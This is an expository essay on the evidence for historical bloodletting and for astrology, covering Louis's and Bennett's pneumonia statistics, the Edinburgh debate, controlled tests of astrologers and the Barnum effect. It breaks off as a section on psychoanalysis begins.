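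Pierre Louis's figures are much more reliable. When he began counting, François Broussais dominated French medicine with the theory that all fevers came from inflamed organs. Broussais's followers put leeches on the skin over the organ they blamed, and France imported 42 million leeches in 1833 alone. Louis had no post at the Paris medical school, but he had access to the wards of the Charité hospital, where he spent years taking case notes and performing autopsies.

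The epidemiologist Alfredo Morabia reconstructs the study in the James Lind Library's *The bloodletting controversy*. From his notes, Louis chose 77 patients who had been in perfect health before developing the same well-defined form of pneumonia. Morabia and a colleague later showed one of Louis's case descriptions to 43 chest physicians, and all agreed with the diagnosis. Louis divided the patients by the day they were first bled.

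| | First bleeding on days 1–4 | First bleeding on days 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 41 | 36 |
| Average age | 41 | 38 |
| Deaths | 18 (44%) | 9 (25%) |

Illness lasted about three days less, on average, in patients bled early. But a far larger share of them died, a result Louis called "startling and apparently absurd".

Louis found a partial explanation in the patients' ages. Although the average ages of those bled early and late were close, the early group had nearly twice as many patients over fifty, and Louis thought that this must have affected the deaths considerably. Brabin (2021), in *The possible effects of iron loss from bloodletting on mortality from pneumonia*, retabulated the records and found that the patients who died at the Charité averaged 49 years old and the survivors 35, which supports Louis on the importance of age.

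The timing also favoured the late group. A patient had to survive until the fifth day to enter it, so anyone who died sooner either counted against early bleeding or did not count at all. Louis realised that the late group might already have passed the worst of the disease. He compared the severity of symptoms in the two groups and found no difference, but this comparison can't fully remove the bias.

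The study also had no unbled group, so Louis could compare early bleeding with late bleeding, but not with no bleeding at all. He therefore could not tell from his figures whether both schedules did harm.

Morabia reanalysed the data with modern statistics and got a p-value of 0.07, meaning that if timing made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about seven times in a hundred. By the usual cut-off of five in a hundred, Louis had not shown that early bleeding killed people. But the figures are strong evidence against doctors' belief that prompt bleeding saved lives. A rough calculation from the two death rates gives a range from about two fewer deaths per hundred patients with early bleeding to about forty more. A large benefit is well outside that range, though age and timing could have hidden one.

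The shorter illness may partly reflect which patients survived. If early bleeding killed some of the frailest, a larger share of the survivors would have been people who were going to recover quickly anyway. A doctor who judged by the patients who recovered would then have seen quick recovery after prompt bleeding, and would have needed Louis's table to notice the deaths.

Louis concluded that bleeding had only narrow uses, but he still recommended it for severe inflammation of an important organ, on the grounds that it shortened the illness and so lowered the risk of further damage. He also preferred the lancet to leeches, though he had no figures to support that. He had found more deaths among patients bled early, which might have led another doctor to stop bleeding, but he used the results that agreed with the old practice to justify a more limited version of it. His reasoning wasn't foolish,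 since his figures did show a shorter illness and he had no unbled patients for comparison.

Louis also described a better experiment, which he never ran. It would give one treatment to 500 patients taken "indiscriminately" and a different one to another 500 chosen in the same way, then compare the deaths. Critics objected that no two patients are alike. Louis answered that this was why doctors had to count, because nobody could assess a single case precisely, while errors in two large groups would cancel out. That is true of chance differences, but only if nothing about the patients influences which treatment they get.

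A British reviewer of the English translation, *Researches on the Effects of Bloodletting in Some Inflammatory Diseases*, praised Louis in 1837 as a "conscientious and philosophic physician". In Boston, James Jackson added a comparison with his own patients at the Massachusetts General Hospital, who recovered faster than the Parisians. Jackson credited better care and warmer wards, but his patients were also years younger. According to Brabin, many other doctors resisted Louis's findings, but within about twenty years hospitals in at least seven European countries had published death rates for pneumonia. Morabia is more cautious about Louis's influence, since Broussais's theories were already losing support when the book appeared.

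### The disease that was said to have changed

Edinburgh's doctors had largely stopped bleeding patients by the 1850s, and then began to argue about why. Warner's *Therapeutic explanation and the Edinburgh bloodletting controversy* traces the change through a series of epidemics. The fever of 1817 was relapsing fever, which causes a hard, fast pulse. Doctors first tried wine and cold water, and when these failed they began bleeding patients. In the next epidemic, from 1826 to 1829, they bled patients to the point of fainting, usually after taking 20 to 24 ounces (more than half a litre). A doctor who had been a student at the time remembered a prescribing hall so slippery with blood that it was hard to cross.

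In 1831 typhus arrived instead. Doctors bled patients at first, as before, but these patients fainted after losing two or three ounces, so the doctors switched to alcohol and other stimulants. One physician at the Royal Infirmary stopped bleeding fever patients during that epidemic and later wrote that nobody had revived the practice. Over the next two decades his colleagues mostly stopped bleeding pneumonia patients too.

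Textbooks and lectures went on recommending bloodletting even though the doctors who wrote them seldom used it, and as late as 1854 one practitioner called it "one of the grandest agents in the practice of medicine". William Alison, the senior figure in Edinburgh medicine, argued that doctors had been right to bleed in the past and were right to have stopped. He held that since the early 1830s inflammatory diseases had changed from a "sthenic" or strong type, which needed bleeding, to an "asthenic" or weak type, which could not stand it.

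Alison gave three reasons for thinking that pneumonia had changed. The epidemic fevers had plainly changed, so it seemed reasonable that pneumonia had too. In his experience at the bedside, inflammations were weaker than they used to be. And homeopaths, who gave extremely diluted remedies and never bled, had unexpectedly good results with pneumonia, which Alison took to show that the disease now responded to rest and diet alone. But the homeopaths' patients were in effect the unbled group that Louis lacked, and a simpler explanation for how well they did was that pneumonia patients had never needed bleeding.

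Other doctors thought that human bodies, rather than the diseases, had changed. They blamed city life, alcohol, tobacco smoke, tea and coffee, perambulators and railway travel.

The change-of-type theory is a clear example of a protective explanation, because it let doctors give up bloodletting without admitting that it had been wrong. Most leaders of the profession in the 1850s had bled patients heavily in their youth, as had the teachers who made Edinburgh famous. One practitioner said that unless diseases had changed type, those teachers must have been either deceived or deceivers. Edinburgh was also losing its standing as a medical centre, and Warner thinks doctors adopted the theory less for its evidence than because it eased their worries about the profession's status.

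Alison was right, however, that his fever patients differed from those of the 1820s. Relapsing fever had given way to typhus in 1831. Doctors at the time took the two for forms of one fever, but they are separate infections with different causes. An attack of relapsing fever usually ends by itself after several days, so bleeding, or anything else a doctor did, would have looked effective. Alison's mistake was to extend the argument to pneumonia, for which he had only bedside impressions and a theory that depended on such a change.

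Some doctors saw that the theory would undermine their own experience. *A Treatise on the Principles and Practice of Medicine* argued that if diseases could change enough to require a revolution in treatment, the fact would "strike at the root of medical experience". Its author had practised for more than 25 years and was convinced that inflammations had not changed. Past experience can guide treatment only if diseases stay much the same, so Alison's defence of earlier physicians' experience made that experience useless to later ones.

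### Bennett's molecules and Bennett's figures

John Hughes Bennett, professor of the institutes of medicine (roughly, physiology) at Edinburgh, attacked bloodletting in a lecture to students in 1855. He was too young to have practised in the years of heavy bleeding, and he had spent four years studying in France and Germany, where he learned to use the microscope. He had less to lose than Alison from saying that the old masters were wrong, and he said bluntly that if modern practice was correct, the old bleedings had been useless or harmful.

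Bennett's main reason for opposing bleeding was his theory that tissue formed from "molecules", by which he meant tiny granules visible under a microscope. In inflammation, he believed, fluid leaked from the blood into the tissue, and the granules in it had to grow into cells, which then broke up so that the body could clear them away. He thought bleeding delayed recovery by removing the nourishment this growth needed. He therefore gave his pneumonia patients beef tea and, if the pulse weakened, port wine.

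Bennett was wrong that new cells condense out of fluid; they come from the division of existing cells. But his theory led him to drop a harmful treatment and feed his patients. In *Treatment of Inflammation* (1864), he wrote that studying pathology had made him doubt bleeding eighteen years earlier, so his doubt came before most of his own figures. He also gave good reasons for using pneumonia as the test case, including that doctors could identify it reliably by physical signs.

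In *On the Treatment of Pneumonia by Restoratives* (1865), Bennett reported on 129 pneumonia cases he had treated at the Royal Infirmary since 1848. All 105 patients with uncomplicated pneumonia recovered, and four of the other 24 died, for an overall death rate of 3.1%. He said that one patient in three had died under the old treatment.

Bennett counted his own results too generously. He attributed the four deaths to complications such as meningitis and removed them "to arrive at true statistics", leaving 125 cases, all of which had recovered. He also left out two or three exhausted people brought in by the police who died before he saw them, and a few patients he had shared with colleagues. He openly gave his reasons for each omission. But the older figure probably came from records that included patients like these, and Bennett himself warned that general hospital records, which counted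 people admitted when they were already dying, were no guide to results on a teaching ward.

Bennett's patients were also young, averaging about thirty. Nine of the uncomplicated cases had been bled by another doctor before Bennett saw them. The eight whose length of illness was recorded were ill for an average of 21 days, compared with 13 for his patients with one affected lung and between 16 and 17 for those with two. But much of the difference comes from a single patient who was ill for 55 days, and the other seven averaged about 16.

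Bennett's cases included healthy young labourers as well as worn-out seamstresses, and all the uncomplicated ones recovered. This directly answered Alison's argument that bleeding suited strong patients and had become obsolete only because disease was now of a weak type. If Alison were right, vigorous patients should have done badly without bleeding.

Bennett was less convincing about why practice had changed. He credited advances in pathology, but Edinburgh doctors had been giving up bleeding since the early 1830s, before he qualified. A reviewer of his textbook, *Clinical Lectures on the Principles and Practice of Medicine*, pointed out that doctors had stopped bleeding for fever because it did not work, not because they understood fevers any better. The reviewer thought the same might be true of pneumonia. This seems the most likely account, and it would make both sides partly right. Doctors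 did respond when they saw patients collapse after losing a few ounces of blood, but they had no way to tell from this that earlier patients had not needed bleeding either.

The two sides also disagreed about what counted as evidence. Alison held that medical practice should rest "on empirical observation only", meaning observation at the bedside. Bennett wanted to add laboratory work and hospital statistics. Neither proposed dividing pneumonia patients into two groups to compare treatments, although the design was more than two hundred years old and Louis had described it in print. American doctors also joined the dispute. In *Do Inflammations Require a Different Treatment*, Woodworth wrote from Fort Wayne, Indiana, in 1859 that Bennett had the stronger argument.

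### Defenders into the twentieth century

Bleeding never disappeared completely. Even Bennett allowed a small, cautious bleeding on rare occasions to relieve congested lungs, and later doctors defended it mainly for such cases. Macnamara, in *Blood Letting*, described a patient close to suffocating from a swollen throat. The surgeons he consulted would let him cut open the windpipe, but none would let him open a vein. He bled the man anyway, and as the blood flowed the patient thanked God that he could breathe. In 1875 the Philadelphia surgeon Samuel Gross lectured the American Medical Association on bleeding as a lost art. *One of the Lost Arts*, an editorial about the lecture, found most of his positions correct but complained of exaggeration.

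In the 1892 edition of his textbook, William Osler, the most influential medical teacher of his generation, recommended taking about half a litre of blood in some cases of pneumonia. According to Brabin, the advice stayed in successive editions until 1947, on the grounds that bleeding lowers the pressure in the veins when pneumonia overloads the heart.

In 1916 the London physician Leonard Williams announced that bleeding was "coming by its own again". *The Practitioner* reprinted his article a century later as *Blood-letting in 1916*. Sir Clifford Allbutt, a Cambridge professor, supported him, and Williams listed other eminent doctors who bled patients for kidney disease, convulsions in pregnancy and strokes. He said general practitioners had defended the practice for years, but "furtively, shamefacedly". He had been convinced by a visit he made as a student to a young Welsh woman with severe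 asthma. An old country doctor opened a vein with a grimy lancet and took about thirty ounces of blood, and she quickly felt better. The doctor told Williams that nothing else would have relieved her, and Williams never doubted it. But asthma attacks often pass without treatment, so neither man could know whether the bleeding had helped.

Some of these defenders had a better case than Rush did. When a failing heart backs blood up into the lungs, bleeding can ease the patient's breathing, so the relief doctors saw could be a real benefit. But the defenders justified bleeding for asthma and strokes in the same way, by citing eminent names and the relief they had seen at the bedside, so they could not use this method to distinguish the good uses of bleeding from the bad.

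### The iron argument

Brabin, a specialist in tropical child health, has asked whether bleeding might sometimes have helped against infection. Bacteria need iron to grow, and Brabin estimates that taking two litres of blood removes almost 900 milligrams of iron, about a quarter of the total in an average man's body. Repeated bleeding could leave less iron for the bacteria, so moderate bleeding early on might slow an infection, but a large loss would leave the patient anaemic and short of oxygen.

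His evidence comes from the records of Louis and Jackson. Among 103 survivors, the 21 who were first bled within two days of falling ill recovered in about 12 days, compared with 18 for the rest. They had also lost more iron (446 milligrams against 347), a difference that is statistically significant under one version of the test (p = 0.012) but narrowly not under another (p = 0.058). A serious weakness of the comparison is that 13 of the 21 early cases came from Boston, where the survivors averaged 26 years old, compared with 35 and 41 in the two Paris hospitals. The comparison also leaves out the patients who died, and those who died at the Charité had lost more blood on average than the survivors.

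Brabin also collected death rates for pneumonia from European hospitals and from Boston, mostly between 1820 and 1859. Of the 2,648 patients who were bled, 527 (19.9%) died, compared with 447 of the 3,486 (12.8%) who were not. Most of the unbled patients came from later years, when bleeding had gone out of fashion, so changes in diagnosis, diet and the kinds of people admitted could all have contributed to the gap. Four doctors reported both bled and unbled patients from the same hospital.

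| Doctor and city | Deaths with bleeding | Deaths without bleeding |
|---|---|---|
| Dietl, Vienna | 17 of 85 (20.0%) | 36 of 295 (12.2%) |
| Huss, Stockholm | 120 of 1,040 (11.5%) | 161 of 1,576 (10.2%) |
| Todd, London | 4 of 25 (16.0%) | 6 of 53 (11.3%) |
| Bennett, Edinburgh | 222 of 648 (34.3%) | 3 of 115 (2.6%) |

All four comparisons favour not bleeding, but the Edinburgh gap is far larger than the others, and it rests on the figures that Bennett had selected most favourably. The 648 earlier Edinburgh patients were also probably not all heavily bled, since they entered the Infirmary between 1839 and 1849, when its doctors were already giving up bloodletting. If the Edinburgh patients are excluded, Brabin's totals give death rates of 14.6% with bleeding and 13.2% without, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

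Bleeding probably did pneumonia patients more harm than good, especially in the quantities doctors took in the 1820s. But the nineteenth-century counts support that conclusion less firmly than the pooled figures suggest, and doctors abandoned the practice without settling the question. Brabin notes that no one has yet run a randomised trial of bleeding for pneumonia.

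## Astrology: tested many times and still practised

Unlike bloodletting, astrology has faced hundreds of tests. Astrology is the belief that the positions of the Sun, Moon and planets at a particular moment, usually a person's birth, reveal something about character or events on Earth. *An In-Depth Philosophical Critique of Contemporary Western Astrology* (2024), written by opponents of astrology, counts more than 1,000 studies of its main claims since 1900, about half of them by astrologers hoping for support. It reports that nobody has found an effect that matches astrologers' claims and that independent researchers could repeat.

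### How astrologers read a chart

An astrologer uses the date, time and place of a birth to draw a birth chart, a map of the sky at that moment. Carlson (1988) describes the chart's parts in *Astrology*. Astrologers count the Sun and Moon as planets, and the chart places each planet in one of twelve signs and one of twelve houses. The signs are equal sectors of the Sun's yearly path. The houses divide the sky as seen from the birthplace and stand for areas of life such as money. Astrologers also look for aspects, certain angles between two planets that they believe alter the planets' effects.

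This gives an astrologer many factors to choose from. Ten planets, each with a sign and a house, make twenty placements to interpret, and they form 45 pairs that might make an aspect. Two planets are rarely at an exact angle, so astrologers allow a margin of between two and five degrees. If the angles between planets were spread evenly, an astrologer who used only the five major aspects and a two-degree margin would find about four aspects in a typical chart, while one who added the four minor aspects and allowed five degrees would find about twenty. Some of these factors will suggest boldness and others caution, so a client of almost any temperament will match part of the chart.

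Astrologers also disagree about how to draw the chart. Most Western astrologers measure the signs from the Sun's position on the first day of spring, while others measure them from the stars. The two systems have drifted apart by most of a sign since Ptolemy set out Western astrology around AD 140, so they often give the same person different signs. Astrologers also use at least three conflicting ways to divide the chart into houses, two of which don't work for people born inside the polar circles.

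Carlson gives two examples of how easily a chart can be made to fit a person. Geoffrey Dean, an Australian researcher and former astrologer, showed a group of astrologers the chart of the murderer Charles Manson, which they thought was the singer Petula Clark's, and they found her personality in it. Another researcher found three published analyses of John Lennon's chart that each explained, after the event, the exact time of his death, although each used a different birth time.

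### From university subject to private practice

Medieval universities taught astrology alongside astronomy, especially to medical students, who used it to choose when to bleed patients. Rulers kept astrologers at court and consulted them on wars, illness and policy. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler still cast horoscopes as imperial mathematician in Prague, though he rejected much of traditional astrology.

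Astrology lost this standing over the seventeenth century. The French Academy of Sciences, founded in 1666, left it out of its work. In 1675 the first Astronomer Royal, John Flamsteed, drew up a horoscope for the new observatory at Greenwich and wrote a line in Latin on it asking his friends not to laugh. By about 1700 most European universities had stopped teaching astrology. The change came about because educated people adopted a new picture of the heavens, in which planets had no obvious way to shape a character, and not because of a decisive test. Swedish doctors similarly gave up bleeding when their picture of the body changed.

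The public went on buying astrology long after scholars had lost interest. In England, the almanac *Vox Stellarum* sold more than 100,000 copies a year by the late eighteenth century. Starting in the 1930s, newspaper horoscope columns brought astrology to far more readers.

Astrologers have since built professional bodies. The Faculty of Astrological Studies, founded in London in 1948, teaches courses and awards a diploma by examination. In the United States, the National Council for Geocosmic Research gives a series of graded examinations, and other associations award their own certificates. In 1988, Carlson counted at least 18 major associations in Europe, and four in the United States with more than 150 local chapters. Astrologers set and mark these examinations, so a diploma shows that its holder can calculate and interpret charts as the textbooks teach.

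The law generally doesn't require astrologers to hold a certificate, so these associations, unlike the College of Physicians, cannot stop anyone from practising. They also cannot settle what astrologers believe, although the German groups did agree on seven basic statements in 1983. Dean objects in *Basic statements about astrology* that these statements imply astrology is already proven.

### Early tests and a lucky result counted thirty times

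In 1927 thousands of astrologers competed for a prize of $1,000, about a year's wages, by trying to describe three people from their birth data. *Is Astrology Relevant to Consciousness and Psi?* (Dean and Kelly, 2003) reports that all the astrologers failed and contradicted one another.

Around 1960, an experiment by the American psychologist Vernon Clark seemed to go better for the astrologers. He gave thirty of them the same ten pairs of charts. In each pair, one chart belonged to someone with an IQ above 140 and the other to someone with cerebral palsy. On average, the astrologers told the two apart in almost six pairs out of ten, when guessing would give five. Carlson points out that astrologers who learned the same rules will tend to choose the same charts. If those rules happen by luck to fit six of the ten pairs, all thirty astrologers will score about six, so their scores are not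 thirty independent results.

Other researchers compared birth data with people's lives without involving astrologers. The most famous were Michel and Françoise Gauquelin in France, who found no support for most traditional claims. For example, among 623 murderers, Mars appeared in the houses linked to death or trials no more often than expected by chance. Michel Gauquelin called the horoscope "a scientific illusion". But the Gauquelins did report that Mars was slightly more likely to be in certain parts of the sky when sports champions were born. A Belgian committee found a similar pattern among 535 athletes, but a test of 408 American champions did not. Kurtz, Nienhuys and Sandhu (1997), in *Is the "Mars Effect" Genuine?*, judged that independent attempts to repeat the finding had failed, though it still has defenders. Even if the effect were real, it would be too small to help a working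 astrologer.

In 1978 the psychologist Hans Eysenck and the astrologer Jeff Mayo reported a weak link between people's Sun signs and their personalities. The link disappeared when other researchers allowed for the fact that many people know what their sign is supposed to be like and describe themselves accordingly, and Eysenck withdrew the claim.

### Carlson's double-blind test

Carlson was a physics student at Berkeley when he designed the best-known test, which *Nature* published in December 1985. In the preprint, *Double-Blind Test of Astrology* (1983), he explains that scientists dismissed the positive studies as careless, while astrologers dismissed the negative ones for testing claims no serious astrologer believed. He thought both complaints were fair, so he tried to agree on the terms with both sides beforehand.

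Three advisers, all members of the National Council for Geocosmic Research, helped to word the claim that a birth chart reveals a person's general traits, tendencies and main issues in life. They listed about 90 astrologers respected by their peers, and 28 of them agreed to take part. They also chose the California Personality Inventory, a questionnaire of 480 true-or-false items that scores people on 18 scales, because they judged it the personality test closest to what astrologers claim to see. Volunteers had to document their birth times, and a physics professor kept the list linking names to code numbers so that neither Carlson nor the astrologers could know whose chart was whose.

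In the main part of the experiment, an astrologer received a chart and three personality profiles, one of them from the chart's owner, and ranked the profiles by how well they fitted the chart. A guesser would put the right profile first a third of the time. The advisers predicted that astrologers would do so at least half the time. Carlson decided in advance to reject either prediction only if the result was at least 2.5 standard deviations away from it, a stricter standard than psychologists usually apply.

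The astrologers returned 116 charts and put the right profile first for 40 of them, or 34%. This was almost exactly the rate expected by chance and 3.3 standard deviations below the forecast. They were no more accurate when they rated a profile as a very close fit.

In the other part, 83 volunteers were each given three descriptions and tried to pick the one an astrologer had written from their own chart. They succeeded 34% of the time. Carlson drew no conclusion from this, because volunteers also failed to recognise their own questionnaire profiles, so they might have missed an accurate description too. This was fair to the astrologers, but the volunteers' failure to recognise their own profiles also casts doubt on the astrologers' evidence, since they trust their craft largely because clients recognise themselves in readings.

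### Ertel's reanalysis

In *Appraisal of Shawn Carlson's Renowned Astrology Tests* (2009), the German psychologist Suitbert Ertel reanalysed Carlson's data. Carlson had planned to count how often astrologers ranked the right profile first or second, but then argued from their third choices. Ertel did the planned count and found the right profile in the top two 86 times out of 116, against about 77 expected by chance. A guesser would do at least that well about 5.4% of the time. Ertel also pooled the one-to-ten ratings that astrologers gave every profile, and found that correct profiles tended to get slightly higher ratings (p = 0.037).

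Several astrologers took this up. In *Support for astrology from the 1985 Carlson double-blind study* (2010), McRitchie accused Carlson of a skewed design and of ignoring his own criteria. Currey, in *Shawn Carlson's Double-Blind Astrology Experiment*, wrote that the astrologers had succeeded to a degree chance could not explain. Ertel concluded more modestly that the data did not verify astrology but made Carlson's negative verdict untenable.

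Ertel was right that Carlson should have reported the count he had planned, and that 116 charts are too few to exclude a small effect. The 34% result has a margin of error from about 26% to 43%, which rules out the advisers' forecast of 50% but not a true rate of 38%. The positive evidence is weak, though. Both p-values count only deviations in the astrologers' favour, and the result behind the first is 1.61 standard deviations from chance, short of the 2.5 Carlson had set. The ratings, which Ertel calls a replication, came from the same astrologers judging the same charts. Nearly all the surplus in the top-two count comes from second choices, whereas real skill should show most in first choices. Of the 19 profiles rated nine or ten, only five (26%) were correct, which is below chance.

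Ertel also quoted Teresa Hamilton, an astrologer whom Carlson had thanked for suggestions. She complained that he had followed none of them and that the three profiles were often too alike to tell apart. Similar profiles could have made the task harder, but the advisers had approved choosing the profiles at random and predicted success with that method.

### Extraverts, and a prize in the Netherlands

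Dean set a simpler task. He gave a personality questionnaire to over a thousand people, picked the 60 most introverted and the 60 most extraverted, and asked 45 astrologers to tell from the charts which were which. *The Astrotest* (Nanninga, 1996) reports that they were right 50.2% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Dean's design meets the complaint that the people in a test are too alike, since he used only the extremes of a trait that most astrologers believe they can see in a chart. The astrologers did succeed when they could pick up clues from Dean's body language.

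Nanninga, a Dutch sceptic, built a questionnaire from astrologers' suggestions and had seven people fill it in. He offered 5,000 guilders (about $2,500) to anyone who could match all seven people to their birth charts. Forty-four astrologers finished, and of the 36 who stated their expectations, half believed they had matched every one. Random guessing would average one correct match. The astrologers averaged 0.75, half of them had none right, and the best had three.

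Nanninga then asked the astrologers why, and 22 replied. Thirteen said the people had not given enough information, though nearly all the astrologers had asked for less than they received. Ten thought the charts were too similar, and nine suspected that the people had answered untruthfully. Seven concluded that astrology works only in real consultations. Four accepted that astrology could do less than they had thought.

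In *A Scientific Inquiry Into the Validity of Astrology*, McGrew and McFall (1990) gave six expert astrologers life histories, photographs and two personality tests for each of 23 people. The astrologers matched charts to people no better than chance, and no better than someone who knew no astrology. As in the other study, a team of astrologers had written the questionnaire. McRitchie (2011) remarked of both failures that astrologers were apparently "not so good at developing questionnaires". This explanation protects astrology by blaming the failures on astrologers' skill at writing questionnaires.

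### The 2024 test

Spencer Greenberg and André Ferretti of Clearer Thinking, an organisation that makes tools for better reasoning, found that Sun signs do not predict facts about people's lives. Astrologers replied that real astrology uses the whole chart. So Greenberg and Ferretti designed a new test with the help of six astrologers, ran it, and reported the results in *Can astrologers truly gain insights about people from entire astrological charts?* (2024).

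They asked the astrologers what they would want to know about a stranger to guess that person's chart, then put those questions to twelve people. The astrologers saw 50 pieces of information about each person, including a short life story, the person's home life as a child and how lucky the person felt. They also saw five charts, one real and four invented. All five had the same birth year, so the person's age gave no clue, but different Sun and Moon signs. Someone choosing at random would get 2.4 of the twelve right on average. The first person to get at least eleven right would win $1,000.

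Greenberg and Ferretti counted 152 participants as astrologers because they had some experience and, after reading how the test worked, expected to beat chance. These astrologers averaged 2.49 correct answers, with an error range of 2.29 to 2.70. Nobody got more than five, although guessing would have given about three of them a score of six or more. An average of about 2.8 (23%) would have shown some skill in the group.

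| Self-described experience | Astrologers | Thought they had right, of 12 | Had right | Agreement between pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 52 | 5.0 | 2.3 | 22% |
| Experienced amateur | 47 | 6.3 | 2.7 | 23% |
| Between amateur and expert | 38 | 6.7 | 2.4 | 21% |
| Expert, not world-class | 10 | 9.3 | 2.6 | 21% |
| World-class expert | 5 | 10.2 | 2.2 | 28% |

More experienced astrologers were more confident but did not score higher. The five who called themselves world-class were the most confident and scored the lowest, though five people are too few for a reliable comparison with the rest.

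The last column gives the share of questions on which two astrologers of similar experience chose the same chart. The figures include a few people who did not expect to beat chance. Two people guessing at random would agree 20% of the time. If two experts had each answered 85% of the questions correctly, as the world-class group believed they had, they would have agreed on at least 70%. They agreed on 28%, so they cannot both have been that accurate. Any association could make this check without knowing the correct answers, by giving several members the same chart and comparing their readings.

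One result was more favourable to astrology. At the request of people interested in the study, Greenberg and Ferretti looked separately at the 17 participants they could verify as professionals. This group averaged 3.29 correct, which would happen by guessing about three times in a thousand. But they chose this analysis after seeing the data, and it shares the flaw in Clark's experiment, because all 17 judged the same twelve people. On three questions, 47% of the professionals chose the correct chart. On the other nine they were right about 21% of the time, which is chance. The whole excess over chance therefore comes from three people, whose charts may have looked right by the textbook rules. The six professionals with the strongest credentials, such as having written a book, averaged 2.83, which was worse than the other eleven. Greenberg and Ferretti recommend repeating the test with verified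 professionals and many more charts.

### Objections to matching tests

Astrologers complain that sceptics don't give them enough time. *Why you can't test astrology using blind chart matches, Part II*, from the practising astrologer's newsletter See By Starlight, objects to a $1,000 challenge that allowed an hour or two for twelve charts, when many astrologers spend that long on one. This is a reasonable criticism of a quick online test, but Nanninga gave his astrologers ten weeks for seven charts, Carlson's worked at home, and neither group did better.

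The same newsletter argues that a person has many sides, so marking a match right or wrong is too crude. Such scoring makes skill harder to see in a single answer, but over hundreds of answers even partial insight would raise the average above chance. The newsletter also says that people hide their troubles and that a few sentences cannot capture a person, but the 2024 test provided far more than a few sentences. A better objection is that people may not know themselves well, since a depressed man may describe himself as cheerful. But in a study by Wyman and Vyse, described in Skeptical Inquirer's *Why Are Millennials Turning to Astrology?* (2018), people identified their own results from a standard personality test 79% of the time and failed to identify their own astrological profiles. Carlson's volunteers may have failed because his profiles were hard to read.

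Some astrologers now blame the negative results on human judges. *Defense of Emergent Effects in Astrology Research* (McRitchie, 2023) relies on a study in which a computer program by Vincent Godbout matched charts to people. The program avoids an astrologer's bias, but its matches may still arise because people have learned to describe themselves by their signs, as in Eysenck's study. And if only a computer can find the effect, astrologers who read charts by eye have still been selling a skill they do not have.

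Others say the astrologer's intuition works only with a real client and disappears when a scientist interferes. A matching test can't refute this claim, but the claim undercuts the astrologers' own reason for confidence. Carlson notes that they believe in astrology because they have seen it produce accurate readings, yet they reject the same kind of observation once someone adds controls. Dean and Kelly reviewed more than forty controlled studies and found no reliable success. They add that astrologers who claimed psychic ability did no better than those who didn't.

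Six astrologers helped to design the 2024 test, which makes it harder to call it a sceptics' trick. After the results, other astrologers said that the people whose charts were used should have answered multiple-choice questions. Neither the six nor any association can declare a test fair on behalf of all astrologers, so any astrologer can reject one that goes badly. The strongest answer to these critics is that the astrologers who took the test raised few doubts beforehand. They had seen the format and expected to do well, and most still thought they had done well when they finished.

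### Why clients are satisfied

In 1949 the psychologist Bertram Forer published a classroom experiment in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*. He gave the 39 students in his introductory course a personality test, and a week later handed each of them a description supposedly based on the results. The descriptions were identical, and Forer had taken most of the sentences from a newsstand astrology book. Dickson and Kelly's *The Barnum Effect in Personality Assessment* reports that the students rated their descriptions 4.3 on average for accuracy, on a scale from 0 (poor) to 5 (perfect). Nobody gave less than 2, and only five gave less than 4.

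A typical sentence of this kind begins "You have a great need for other people to like you". It is true of nearly everybody, so a student who finds it accurate learns nothing about himself. Forer compared such statements to observing that an animal has two eyes, which does not distinguish one vertebrate from another. In Goldman's terms, the client would agree with the reading just as readily if the chart were wrong, so his agreement is not evidence for the chart.

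In one test, Dean gave 22 clients readings that were the opposite of what their charts indicated. NZ Skeptics' *Belief in the Stars is not a Good Sign* (1989) reports that people rated the readings as successful regardless of the content. Dean and Kelly quote a British astrologer who noticed that some of the best readings come from the wrong chart and took this as a sign of psychic ability.

The client's responses also shape a consultation. In the readings Carlson observed, the astrologers backed away from a statement when the client disagreed, tried other interpretations until one fitted, and mentioned only the successes in summing up. Dean and Kelly describe a psychologist who was amazed by what an astrologer knew about her, until she listened to the recording and found that she had supplied every clue herself. An astrologer can do this without being dishonest. Several times a week she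 sees a client moved by how well a reading fits, just as Rush saw a patient's pulse soften when he bled them. She learns which remarks move people, but has no reason to suspect that another chart would have worked as well.

### A practice that clients keep alive

Bloodletting declined when doctors changed their minds, because patients got it mainly from doctors. Astrologers had already lost their place in the universities and the courts by the eighteenth century, but this did not reduce their income from almanacs and private clients. Clients need no referral and pay astrologers directly. Carlson put the price of an hour's session in 1988 at $50 to $200 or more. An astrologer with real insight would have no advantage in this market, since clients cannot tell an accurate reading from one that merely feels accurate. Astrologers' mistakes are also seldom fatal, so critics have few deaths to point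 to.

Most people who use astrology expect little from it. *30% of Americans Consult Astrology, Tarot Cards or Fortune Tellers* (Rotolo, 2025) reports an October 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 9,593 American adults, in which 27% believed that the stars and planets can affect people's lives, compared with 29% in 2017. Belief was highest among women under 50, at 43%. Gallup polls between 1990 and 2005 put belief at 23% to 28%, so decades of failed tests have not visibly reduced it.

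In the same survey, 28% said they consulted astrology or a horoscope at least once a year. Of all adults, 20% said they used astrology, tarot cards or fortune tellers mostly for fun, and 10% said they did so mostly for helpful insights. Only 1% rely on these practices a lot for major decisions, and another 5% rely on them a little. A failed experiment matters little to someone who reads a horoscope for fun. The 6% who rely on these practices for major decisions still amount to some 15 million Americans, enough to support a profession.

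## Psychoanalysis: training, resistance and late outcome trials

To be recognised as a psychoanalyst, a person has usually had to spend years in analysis with an established analyst and then satisfy that analyst's colleagues. Sigmund Freud, a Viennese neurologist, developed psychoanalysis in the 1890s to treat patients whose paralyses, phobias and compulsions had no physical cause he could find. His followers came to dominate American psychiatry after the Second World War. According to Douglas Kirsner's *Life Among the Analysts*, they chaired half of the country's psychiatry departments until the late 1960s. Most of the good evidence on whether their patients did better than other people came after they had lost that position.

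### A theory and a treatment

Freud's theory starts with repression, in which the mind pushes painful memories and unacceptable wishes out of awareness. These stay active and return in disguised form as dreams, slips of the tongue and neurotic symptoms. Freud held that the important wishes are mostly sexual or aggressive and date from early childhood.

In treatment, the patient lies down and says whatever comes to mind. The analyst listens for gaps and patterns and offers interpretations, which are statements of the hidden wish or memory behind the patient's words. Over time the patient starts to feel the love, fear or resentment towards the analyst that he once felt towards a parent. Freud called this transference, and the analyst can interpret it as it happens. Once the patient recognises the repressed material as his own, the symptom should lose its purpose.

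In 1923 Freud defined psychoanalysis as a way of investigating the mind, a treatment for neurosis and the body of knowledge that came out of both. The treatment and the knowledge can fail separately. A patient may recover because somebody listened to her attentively four times a week, even if every interpretation was wrong. Or the theory might correctly explain where her phobia came from, but hearing the explanation might not relieve it. Medicine already had an example in Bennett's treatment for pneumonia, which was better than the theory behind it.

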